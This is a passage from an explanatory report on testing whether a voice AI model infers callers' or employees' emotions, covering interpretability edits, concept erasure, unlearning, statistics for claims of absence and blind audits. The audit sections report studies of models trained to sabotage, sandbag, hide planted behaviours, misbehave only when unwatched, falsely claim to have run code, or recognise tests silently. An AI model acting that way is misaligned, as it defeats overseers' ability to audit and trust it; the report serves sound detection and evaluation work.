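The tip rates matter as well as the gap, because the gap would also have fallen to zero if the edit had damaged the model so badly that it never gave the tip. The rate after calm recordings hardly changed, while the rate after angry ones fell towards it. This is what we would expect if the edit had removed a response to anger.

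Removing a random direction is a fairly easy control to pass because it changes the activations very little. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, a random direction accounts for, on average, only 1/4,096 of the activations' squared length. A tougher control would be to remove a direction along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the anger direction, such as one that separates two topics of conversation. If that also closed the gap, the developer could not attribute the effect to anger.

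The 81% figure is also much less certain than it looks. If the 0.4-point gap comes from 24 pairs in which only the angry version got the tip and 20 in which only the calm version did, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.7 points. The edit may therefore have removed the whole effect or only a small part of it. The drop of 1.7 points has an interval of roughly −0.2 to 3.6 if the errors in the two gaps are independent. Using the same recordings and the same random choices in both runs should narrow that interval. With 10,000 scripts and the same rates, it would be about 1.1 to 2.3 points even if the errors were independent.

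Such shares also don't have to add up to 100%. If the model tends to give the tip only when it encodes both anger and a raised voice, removing either direction will close most of the gap. The developer might then attribute 81% of the effect to anger and 70% to volume. These figures overlap because each is the share of the effect that disappears when one direction is removed.

### Edits that create a route the model does not normally use

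Steering or patching can make a model behave as though it used a direction that it normally ignores. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so the network simply returns $x$. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

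Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit would have given the same output, but this patch left that unit unchanged. It used the difference between the two runs in the first unit to activate the second, which is never active in normal use, and the second unit changed the output.

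Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They patched activations between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders. Patching one direction in one MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but replacing all of that layer's activations strengthened the preference by 8%. Since replacing the whole layer did not weaken the preference, the model is unlikely to normally rely on that single direction to choose the name.

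Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method that found the direction, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information, and they think the evidence is weak because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in the model's preference because several components often contribute to one answer, and each may be too weak to change it alone.

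The reply's best argument is against one of the tests for such cases. The test removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores, patches only the rest, and treats a much smaller effect as a warning sign. Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit of the tiny network, which does carry the signal, and only a fifth of the effect remained. They got that figure by using the remaining part at its reduced length. When it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it produces the full output of 5, but so does the remaining part of the misleading direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The comparison with the whole layer does not depend on this test.

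For the call centre, what matters is whether mood affects the notes in ordinary use. If steering towards anger produces more "stay calm" tips but ablation leaves the gap between the notes for angry and calm recordings unchanged, the developer may have found a route from mood to notes that is normally inactive. That would not show that mood affects today's notes, although a later change to the product might activate the route.

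The problem extends beyond one method. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce activations unlike any the model computes by itself. For example, if all natural activations lay within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) would give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. In a voice model, an edit might similarly combine the signs of a furious speaker with those of a slow, quiet one.

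Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. But Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes changes the network's decision by activating a unit that no natural input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the decision would think the edit had worked as intended. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural range and repeating it in different contexts, because an edit with no visible effect in one context may change the output in another.

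### Why a null result is weaker evidence

The developer may steer and ablate anger and find that the notes do not change. For this null result to support the claim that the model does not use anger, the developer must have had a good direction, edited every place that mattered and been able to detect an effect. A well-controlled positive result needs only one direction and one set of layers to work.

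*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how a test can be too weak to detect an effect. It tested whether Mistral-7B uses the demographic identity in a prompt when predicting how a group answers survey questions. Patching one to three attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry out its attention step, changed nothing. But even replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their average error, so the patches could hardly have had a detectable effect.

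Robbani then patched all 32 heads of a layer together and tested six pairs of attributes. Only the effect for race combined with political ideology held up after correction for the number of tests at that layer. Patching that pair recovered 42% of the shift that came from changing the whole identity. The activations for that pair were among the worst at reflecting how groups actually differ in their opinions, and no effect held up for the pairs where the activations were best. How well an attribute is encoded is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

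The developer should therefore measure the total effect before investigating how the model produces it. In the call-centre example, the paired test found an effect of 2.1 points. If it had found none, ablation would have had nothing to reduce, and finding that the notes stayed the same after ablation would have added little evidence.

Redundancy is another cause of misleading null results. Robbani edited one layer at a time, so the model may have used copies of the same information in other layers, as probably happened with Transluce's one-layer edits. Makelov and colleagues also point to backup components, which do little until an edit disables the component that normally performs the function. If the voice model had such a backup for anger, ablating the main route might leave the gap at 2.1 points even though that route normally produces all of it. Editing every layer and token, as Karvonen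 and Marks did, reduces this risk but can miss information that lies along a different direction.

Effects in different contexts can also cancel out. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that steering along one direction made a model more likely to answer yes in simple contexts. On questions about chakras, the same steering had opposite effects in an empty context and after a full conversation. If steering towards anger added tips in short calls and removed them in long ones, the average effect over all calls could be close to zero. The developer should report results separately for short and long calls, and for different points within a long call.

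## Removing or suppressing an inference

Suppose the call-centre developer's tests all indicate that the voice model infers employees' anger and that this changes the coaching notes. The developer could change the model's inputs, the questions it will answer, its activations, its weights or its training data. Ideally the fix would end the effect on employees and make it easier to show that the effect is gone. Most of the available fixes do little to make this easier to show, and some make it harder.

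### Sending a transcript instead of the voice

The simplest fix is to have separate software transcribe the call and give the general model only the text. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) recommends considering this whenever a task doesn't need the sound. It relies on the principle of least privilege, the computer security rule that each part of a system should get only the access its job requires.

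In one of their experiments, they had 43 synthetic voices read the same sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. The sample was small, and some variations of the experiment showed less bias or none. But a model given only a transcript would have received the same input every time, so the voices could not have caused any gap.

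Withholding the voice works at all three levels, because the general model cannot encode, use or express a vocal cue that it never receives. But a transcript also omits useful sounds. Mangla found that the transcripts in his tests missed 35 of 36 second voices, such as someone coaching the caller, and 11 of 13 background sounds. When the sound of a call meant that the caller needed protection, a pipeline that read only transcripts still carried out the routine request 58% of the time, compared with 41% for systems that heard the call.

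A partial solution is to anonymise the voice with software that alters the recording to hide who is speaking. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026), this made speakers harder to identify from the models' activations but lowered response quality by 7% to 22%. Anonymised speech can also still reveal other traits. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026), a classifier identified the speaker's gender correctly 80% of the time after one anonymisation method and 47% after another. The classifier was trained on ordinary speech, so one trained on anonymised speech might be more accurate. The study covered gender, age, accent and profession but not emotion, which the developer would have to test separately.

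### Training the model to decline

Refusal training targets only what the model expresses, and it doesn't reliably prevent even that. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to infer emotions from a voice. He, Qi and colleagues gave it 174 acted recordings, presented as a law firm's client talking to a paralegal. The system instructions told it to refuse emotion recognition at work, while the user's message pressed it to answer anyway. It refused only 43.1% of the time. It always refused when given transcripts instead, so it could apply the rule but did so much less reliably with recordings.

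Instructions also work better for some attributes than others. *HearSay Benchmark* tested six voice models with instructions not to infer personal attributes. The average refusal rate for questions about income rose from 28% to almost 100%, but the rate for questions about gender stayed below 1%.

Telling a model to be neutral about a sensitive attribute can make it mention that attribute. Liu and colleagues told a model that summarises hospital notes to be neutral about demographics. Probes could still predict patients' recorded race from its activations about as well as before, and 46% of the summaries now contained terms such as "race" or "racial identity", mostly echoing the instruction.

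Refusals also make it harder to show that an inference is absent, because when a model declines to answer, testers lose their easiest way of finding out whether it could have.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

Erasure edits the model's activations while it runs, so that a probe can no longer detect the attribute. The edit stays in the product, unlike ablation in a test. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known method with a mathematical guarantee.

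Let $h$ be the activations and let the label $z$ be 1 for an angry employee and 0 for a calm one. If a share $p$ of employees are angry, the covariance between activations and label is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = p(1-p)\,(\bar{h}_{\text{angry}} - \bar{h}_{\text{calm}})$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{angry}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{calm}}$ are the average activations for each group. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two averages are equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that in this case no linear classifier can achieve a lower average penalty than a constant guess, and that the reverse also holds.

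The first half of the proof covers convex penalties, which include the one used to train logistic probes. With such a penalty, replacing each output in a group with the group's average output never raises the average penalty. A linear probe's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activations. So if the two groups have the same average activations, they get the same average output, and the probe does no better than if it always gave that output.

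LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the overall average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ picks out the part along the direction in which the rescaled activations vary with the label. $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activations. With two groups, this removes a single direction.

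An invented example shows what the guarantee leaves out. Suppose erasure leaves one number, which is −1 or 1 for calm employees and −3 or 3 for angry ones, with all four values equally common. Both groups average 0, so the best logistic probe gives every employee a 50% chance of being angry. But a probe that squares the number classifies everyone correctly. Even the simple rule "angry if above 2" is right for three of the four values, which is possible because the guarantee covers only convex penalties and accuracy is not one.

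Nonlinear probes can still recover much of the information about an attribute after linear erasure. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image models on photographs of faces, for 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the erasure had an AUC of exactly 0.5 (chance), as the mathematics requires. On new photographs, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. If a developer erased anger with LEACE and reported that a linear probe was at chance on the recordings used to fit the erasure, the result would show only that the software had run correctly.

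The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they can turn the remaining information back into a signal that a linear probe can read. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the concept at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have already changed. They suspect that hiding a concept from every nonlinear predictor without damaging other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

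Erasing a concept from a model harms its performance more when the model relies more on that concept. Erasing gender from a language model's representations of short biographies lowered a classifier's accuracy in predicting the person's profession from 79.3% to 77.3%, and more than halved the average gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession. Erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

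Erasure also causes a problem when the attribute is correlated with something the product must report. Suppose angry employees interrupt customers more often, and the notes have to mention interruptions. A score that tracks only interruptions will be higher on average for angry employees. After LEACE, no linear score can have that difference, so a linear score that still tracks interruptions must rate angry and calm employees differently when they interrupt equally often. The score then depends on anger, which the developer wanted to avoid.

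*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves this for linear scores and demonstrates it with chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. LEACE cut the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attack could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771. A variant that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis raised the classifier's AUC to 0.865 and left the attack's AUC at 0.767. The call-centre developer would do better with this variant, but neither version prevents a nonlinear classifier from detecting the hidden attribute.

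Developers can also train a model to hide an attribute. Liu and colleagues did this for race at the last token of the prompt, but the effect wore off with further training. A nonlinear probe identified race correctly 20.6% of the time after 1,200 training steps, close to the 20% expected by chance, but 22.8% of the time after 2,000 steps. A classifier that read only the finished summaries was correct 29.9% of the time, and it did about as well on summaries written by people. Facts about a patient's illness and treatment can hint at race, and a useful summary has to include them.

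### Unlearning and filtered training data

Unlearning changes the model's weights by training it further until it performs badly on a chosen subject. Data filtering removes the subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlike refusal training, both methods try to remove the ability itself.

Unlearned abilities often return after further training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous knowledge. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no tested method withstood 200 steps of further training. For the older methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the original scores on a test of hazardous biology. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found much weaker recovery unless the new training included the forgotten examples. That study used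 facts about invented authors, which appear nowhere else, and this may explain the difference. Emotion inference is more like the biology case, because almost any conversation gives a model practice at inferring emotions.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* shows that a developer who keeps control of the weights can reapply the unlearning step after each round of training, using little compute. The call-centre developer could do this if it hosts the model itself, but not if customers run and adapt their own copies.

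Filtering the training data lasts longer than adding safeguards after training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studied medical knowledge in models of 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover that knowledge as an unlearned model did, and a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many.

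Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained the model against some of the removed documents at intervals during its main training. They then measured how much medical text each model of about 1 billion parameters needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model could.

| Method | Medical text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Filtering out medical documents | 0.10 million tokens |
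| Filtering out documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering out individual medical tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents and training against some of them | 2.09 million tokens |

The last method is 20 times as resistant as filtering alone, but 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's main training. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they are not directly comparable because the studies used different subjects and different definitions of recovery.

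More importantly, nearly all of this work concerns factual knowledge. A developer can find and remove documents about viruses, but signs of emotion appear throughout novels, emails, reviews and most recorded speech. The closest work on voices, *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2025), studies how to remove the influence of particular training data from systems that detect emotion or depression while keeping their performance high. This protects the people in the recordings, but the system still infers emotions.

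### Inferences that rules and developers want

Some inferences that a developer might remove are also safety features. Mangla's scenarios draw on rules that protect customers. British gambling operators must verify a customer's age before accepting a bet, so if a bettor sounds like a child, the right response is to suspend the bet and check the bettor's age. Under British guidance, financial firms should respond to signs that a customer is vulnerable, which may include how the customer sounds.

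Developers build such features openly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's current voice product checks conversations as they unfold and can offer support resources or end the call. OpenAI does not say whether these checks use tone of voice or only words. Before release, testers examined how the models handled childlike voices and self-harm, and whether they would identify speakers or their sensitive traits. The product therefore has to respond to some signs about a person and decline to report others.

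In the call-centre case, the developer may want to detect a customer's distress, which the AI Act permits as a high-risk use, but must not infer the employee's. Erasing emotion from a general model would prevent both inferences. If the phone system records the two sides separately, the developer could send the customer's audio to a small dedicated detector and give the general model only text. The detector would need its own legal justification, but the developer could test it separately.

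### Whether a model can lose emotion and still understand language

The case against removing or suppressing the inference is that emotion is closely tied to meaning. "Oh yeah, sign me up for that, sounds amazing" can be an acceptance or a refusal depending on the tone, and in one of Mangla's scenarios a system that misses the sarcasm enrols an unwilling customer. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the sensitivity to voices that helps a model answer well also lets it infer emotion and identity. The tie is even closer in text, where a model can't summarise a complaint that "your agent lost her temper" without representing somebody's anger.

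Narrow edits have sometimes done little harm to a model's performance. Karvonen and Marks found this for race and gender in hiring decisions, and Zhao and colleagues found it for single emotions in voice models. Neither result shows that an edit can stop a model from inferring emotion altogether. But many voice models rely so little on tone that losing it would not hurt them much. In Mangla's tests, the median voice system scored no higher than the pipeline that read only transcripts.

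*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the loss varies between models and tasks. Erasing acoustic information from Qwen2-Audio lowered its performance by 18.0% on a test of emotion in dialogue, a larger effect than in the other model studied.

It seems that a general model can do without inferring emotion from tone, with some loss of performance, but not without inferring it from words. A developer who promised to remove both inferences would probably either break the promise or ruin the model's summaries.

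### What a transcript leaves in the call-centre case

Withholding the voice is the best of these options for the call-centre developer, because it removes vocal cues from the general model's input by design. It is also the only option that clearly makes the absence of the inference easier to show. The developer can play the 1,000 pairs of angry and calm recordings to the transcription software and compare the transcripts. Suppose, for illustration, that 940 pairs give identical text. The general model receives the same input for both recordings in each of those pairs, so the employee's tone cannot affect the notes, and a regulator can confirm this without seeing any activations. The developer then needs to do further testing only on the other 60 pairs.

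Those 60 matter because a transcript can carry tone in other ways. The software might add exclamation marks or labels such as "[sighs]", or make more mistakes when someone shouts. Timestamps show how fast an employee spoke. The developer should remove the labels and timestamps and check whether the remaining differences affect the notes.

The transcription software also still processes the audio of the call. Koduru and colleagues could read speaking style from the activations of Whisper, which only transcribes. The developer could therefore claim that tone does not reach the part of the product that writes the notes, but not that the product never encodes tone.

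The general model can still infer an employee's anger from the words that remain, for example if she says that she is furious or a customer tells her "there's no need to shout at me". This inference would probably not breach the emotion ban, but it would contradict the developer's documentation. Names, dialect and remarks about family or faith also stay in the text, so the developer still has to test whether the model infers sensitive attributes.

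## How strong a claim of absence the tests can support

Suppose the developer now sends its general model only transcripts, and its tests find nothing wrong. No coaching note in the sample describes an employee's mood, and angry and calm recordings get much the same advice. But a small or careless test could also have found nothing. To base a claim on this result, the developer has to work out how often the model could still be inferring emotions without the tests detecting it.

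### The rule of three

Reviewers read the coaching notes from 3,000 randomly chosen calls, and none describes an employee's mood. (The call-centre numbers in this example and the later ones are invented.) If a share $p$ of all notes did describe a mood, the chance of drawing $n$ notes without finding one would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

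$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule works for samples larger than about 30. For 3,000 notes, the limit is about 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who may assume that a complication they have never seen never happens.

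If the product handles ten million calls a day, a limit of 0.1% still allows about 10,000 notes a day that describe someone's mood. To lower the limit to one note a day, reviewers would have to read 30 million notes and find none that describe a mood. If they found one such note among the 3,000, the limit would rise only to about 0.16%, but the developer could no longer say that no note describes an employee's mood.

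The rule also assumes that the calls are independent and that the developer drew them at random from the calls the claim covers. If the 3,000 calls came from only 30 employees, and the model described the moods of some employees but never of others, the sample would effectively contain 30 cases, and the limit would be about 10%.

Reviewers also miss things. "You seemed a bit short with him" describes a mood, but a tired reviewer could pass over it. To measure this, the developer mixes 100 notes of this kind into the pile, and the reviewers flag 60 of them. Their sensitivity $s$, the share of real cases they catch, is therefore about 60%, and the limit becomes

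$$p \approx \frac{3}{n s} = \frac{3}{3{,}000 \times 0.6} \approx 0.17\%$$

or about 17,000 notes a day.

The 60% is itself an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. A cautious developer would use 50%. It would also use the slightly stricter limit in *single event*, a statistics note on a University of York site, which allows a 2.5% chance of a clean sample instead of 5% and so replaces the 3 with about 3.7. These changes give a limit of 0.25%. Each of the two estimates has at most a 2.5% chance of being too optimistic, so the combined limit holds with at least 95% confidence. The developer could then claim that at most 0.25% of its notes in March described an employee's mood, which is a weaker claim than "never" but one a regulator can check.

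### How small an effect counts as none

The rule of three works for the claim that the model does not express mood, because a reviewer can judge each note separately, but not for the claim that mood makes no difference to the notes, because that depends on comparing two rates. When comparing rates, developers often wrongly treat a difference that was "not statistically significant" as no difference. A test with only 100 pairs of recordings would usually miss the 2.1-point effect in the original product, so a developer who wanted to report no effect could run a small test.

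Equivalence testing removes that incentive. Before running the test, the developer fixes a margin, the largest effect in either direction that it will treat as no effect. It then has to show that the true effect lies within that margin. The usual method runs two tests, one to rule out an effect above the margin's upper limit and one to rule out an effect below its lower limit. If each test allows a 5% error rate, passing both is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval falling entirely within the margin.

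Suppose the margin is one percentage point in either direction. The developer repeats the paired test on the changed product, first with 1,000 pairs and then with 20,000.

| Test | Tip only after the angry version | Tip only after the calm version | Gap in points (90% interval) | Significant difference? | Shown to be within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original product, 1,000 pairs | 35 | 14 | 2.1 (1.0 to 3.2) | Yes | No |
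| Changed product, 1,000 pairs | 24 | 20 | 0.4 (−0.7 to 1.5) | No | No |
| Changed product, 20,000 pairs | 480 | 400 | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 pairs, the changed product shows no significant effect, but the true effect could still be 1.5 points, so the developer has not shown that it is negligible. With 20,000 pairs, the product clearly shows an effect, perhaps because shouting changes some of the transcripts, but it is smaller than the margin. The developer can then say that tone changes the rate of this tip by less than one point, but not that tone makes no difference.

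The margin depends on how much harm is acceptable, which statistics can't determine. If employees sound angry in 5% of ten million daily calls, a one-percentage-point effect means 5,000 extra "stay calm" tips a day. A regulator might accept that for a private training note but not for one that a manager reads before an appraisal. The developer also has to commit to the margin before seeing the data, since otherwise it could always choose one just wide enough to pass.

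The same reasoning applies to probes. A probe that scores 51% on 1,000 recordings, which is close to chance, could have a true accuracy as high as 54%. Even a much larger test would show only that the chosen class of probes can't detect mood to any useful degree.

### Positive controls

All these limits depend on whether the tests would have caught the inference if the model had made it. The only direct way to find out is to run the tests on positive controls, which are models known to make the inference. The developer trains 20 versions of the voice model to let an employee's anger change the notes without ever mentioning the anger, and trains 20 harmless versions in a similar way. Testers who don't know which is which examine all 40 and identify 18 of the 20 covert models.

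That is a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. Even 20 out of 20 would give a lower limit of only 83%. These rates are for whole models, so the developer can't use them in place of the reviewers' 60% rate for single notes.

The harmless versions matter because testers who flagged every model would catch all 20 covert ones. Suppose the testers wrongly flag 2 of the 20 harmless versions, or 10%. If a regulator starts with a 50% estimate that the real product makes the inference, a clean result from testers with a 90% detection rate should lower that estimate to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. If the true detection rate is only 68%, the estimate should be 0.32/(0.32 + 0.9), or about 26%.

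The planted effects must also be as faint as the effect that worries the regulator. Testers who catch a model that gives angry employees 20 points more "stay calm" tips may still miss one that gives them 2 points more. The developer in this case already has an unusually good control, because the original version of its product responded to anger without anyone planting the response. If the tests don't detect that response, they are too weak to support a claim of absence.

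### What blind audits have caught

Recent blind audits have looked for other hidden behaviours, such as sabotage, so their success rates don't apply directly to emotion inference, but they show how widely such rates can vary.

The best result comes from Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two benign versions. An AI agent tested all five models, and a researcher who didn't know which was which reviewed the results and classified all five correctly within two hours. However, the saboteur models weren't trained to hide, and catching three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29%.

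The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured them. The call-centre developer could make the same mistake if it reported only an average score for its notes, so somebody should read the highest-scoring notes.

Auditors did far worse against people who were trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of them to score below their real ability on tests. A second team had 160 hours of working time to find out which. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues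 say five models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Audits by people often rely on small samples. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, points out that an auditor who has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, that auditors differ in skill, and that experts are scarce. AI auditors can start afresh as often as needed. One such agent found a model's hidden goal in 13% of single attempts, and 42% of the time when researchers pooled the findings of many. Another found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to review many suspicious conversations to confirm them.

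The largest of these tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 planted behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent, allowed ten guesses per attempt, named the right behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool. The agent ran on a small model, so an agent using a stronger model might do better.

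The result depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows how well results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The call-centre developer should therefore plant the inference in several different ways and report the detection rate for each, because a single average would depend on how many easy cases it included.

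False alarm rates vary just as much. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers at a time from a model and decided whether the model had a hidden quirk. For a model with no planted quirk, it correctly reported none in only 8% of attempts under one prompt, and in about half under two others. Its false alarms were usually claims that the model aimed to maximise user engagement, which could be said of almost any chatbot. If such an auditor reported that the voice model "adapts to the employee's emotional state", the developer should check whether it reports the same about models that have never received audio.

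### Further training as an upper estimate

The hardest claim for a developer to support is that the model cannot infer emotion from a voice. This claim concerns the original audio model, or any version that again receives sound. Prompts alone test it poorly, because a refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes prompt-based tests as giving a lower bound on what a model can do, while changing its weights or activations gives a more cautious, upper estimate.

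Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two common methods of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests. The other is to train the model further on the task being tested. The call-centre developer could use the second method by training the voice model on thousands of recordings labelled by emotion, then testing it on new speakers. If the model still did no better than chance, that would be good evidence that it can't infer emotion from tone.

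Failing to restore emotion inference through training would not prove that the model lacks the ability, because a better training method might succeed. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes brought out a model's hidden abilities long after its release. The positive controls also help test the training method. If it can't restore emotion inference in a model that the developer has trained to conceal it, its failure on the real product is little evidence that the ability is absent.

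Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every underperforming model. But the same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not show that a model had been hiding anything.

### Whether the ability was there before

If the voice model can name emotions only after further training, a regulator could argue that the training uncovered an existing ability. The developer could reply that the training taught the model something new. Both explanations fit the model's behavior before that training, because a model with a hidden ability can behave the same as one without it, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

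They propose measuring how much the model had to learn. For each training example $i$, record the penalty $\ell_i$ for the model's prediction just before it trains on that example. Then subtract $L$, the average penalty of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Excess description length (EDL) adds up, in bits, how much the model's loss on each training recording exceeds its final loss. Suppose the voice model trains on 1,000 recordings, half of them angry. It starts by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per recording, and ends at 0.3 bits. If the loss reaches 0.3 after five recordings, the EDL is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 bits, and the model almost certainly had the ability already. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000 recordings, the EDL is about 350 bits, and most of the ability probably came from the training.

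Experiments suggest that a model needs little training to show an ability it already has. *Bits That Count* reports that when the ability is already there, a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of the model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap. So few parameters seem unlikely to hold a new skill.

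Researchers still disagree about whether longer training teaches a model new abilities or uncovers ones it already has. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a growing consensus that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, mostly makes it more likely to give answers it could already reach. The paper's results conflict with that view, though they come from one model in one subject. But it also describes its method as bringing out reasoning abilities that were "already present but dormant", which suggests that uncovering and teaching are not sharply distinct.

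For the call centre, the amount of training needed to make the product name emotions may matter more than where the ability came from. If ten labelled calls are enough, any customer able to train the product could do it in an afternoon. If it takes 100,000, the developer can reasonably argue that the product it sold could not name emotions.

Neither result shows whether the model infers emotion in its ordinary work. A method that comes closer is limited-parameter finetuning, from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). It trains a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but allows only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. The measure is

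$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour after training a share of the parameters}}{\text{behaviour after training all of them}}$$

Kane and colleagues built five models that behaved badly only when their instructions implied that nobody was checking, plus a well-behaved control for each. Ten kinds of prompting attack produced the bad behaviour about equally often in both groups, so a tester using only those attacks could not have told them apart. Training 5% of the parameters to bring out the behaviour distinguished each of the five models from its control. Training all the parameters removed the difference because the controls learned the behaviour too.

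They also tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. One version of the open model Qwen sometimes produces false claims that it has run computer code. With 5% of the parameters trained, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour, but 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier search had not found either of those two behaviours in the model.

The call-centre developer could train its model on notes that respond to an employee's anger and, separately, on notes that respond to something irrelevant, such as a humming fridge. If the model learned to respond to anger much more readily, that would suggest it already tended to do so. The method cannot yet support a claim of absence, because Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

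### When a model recognises a test

Results from tests apply to real calls only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently, even if its answer doesn't mention the test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response, used their autoencoder to describe the activations at each, and counted the response as showing awareness if any description referred to an evaluation. They counted two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 standard evaluations. In seven of those ten, no response stated that the model might be taking a test.

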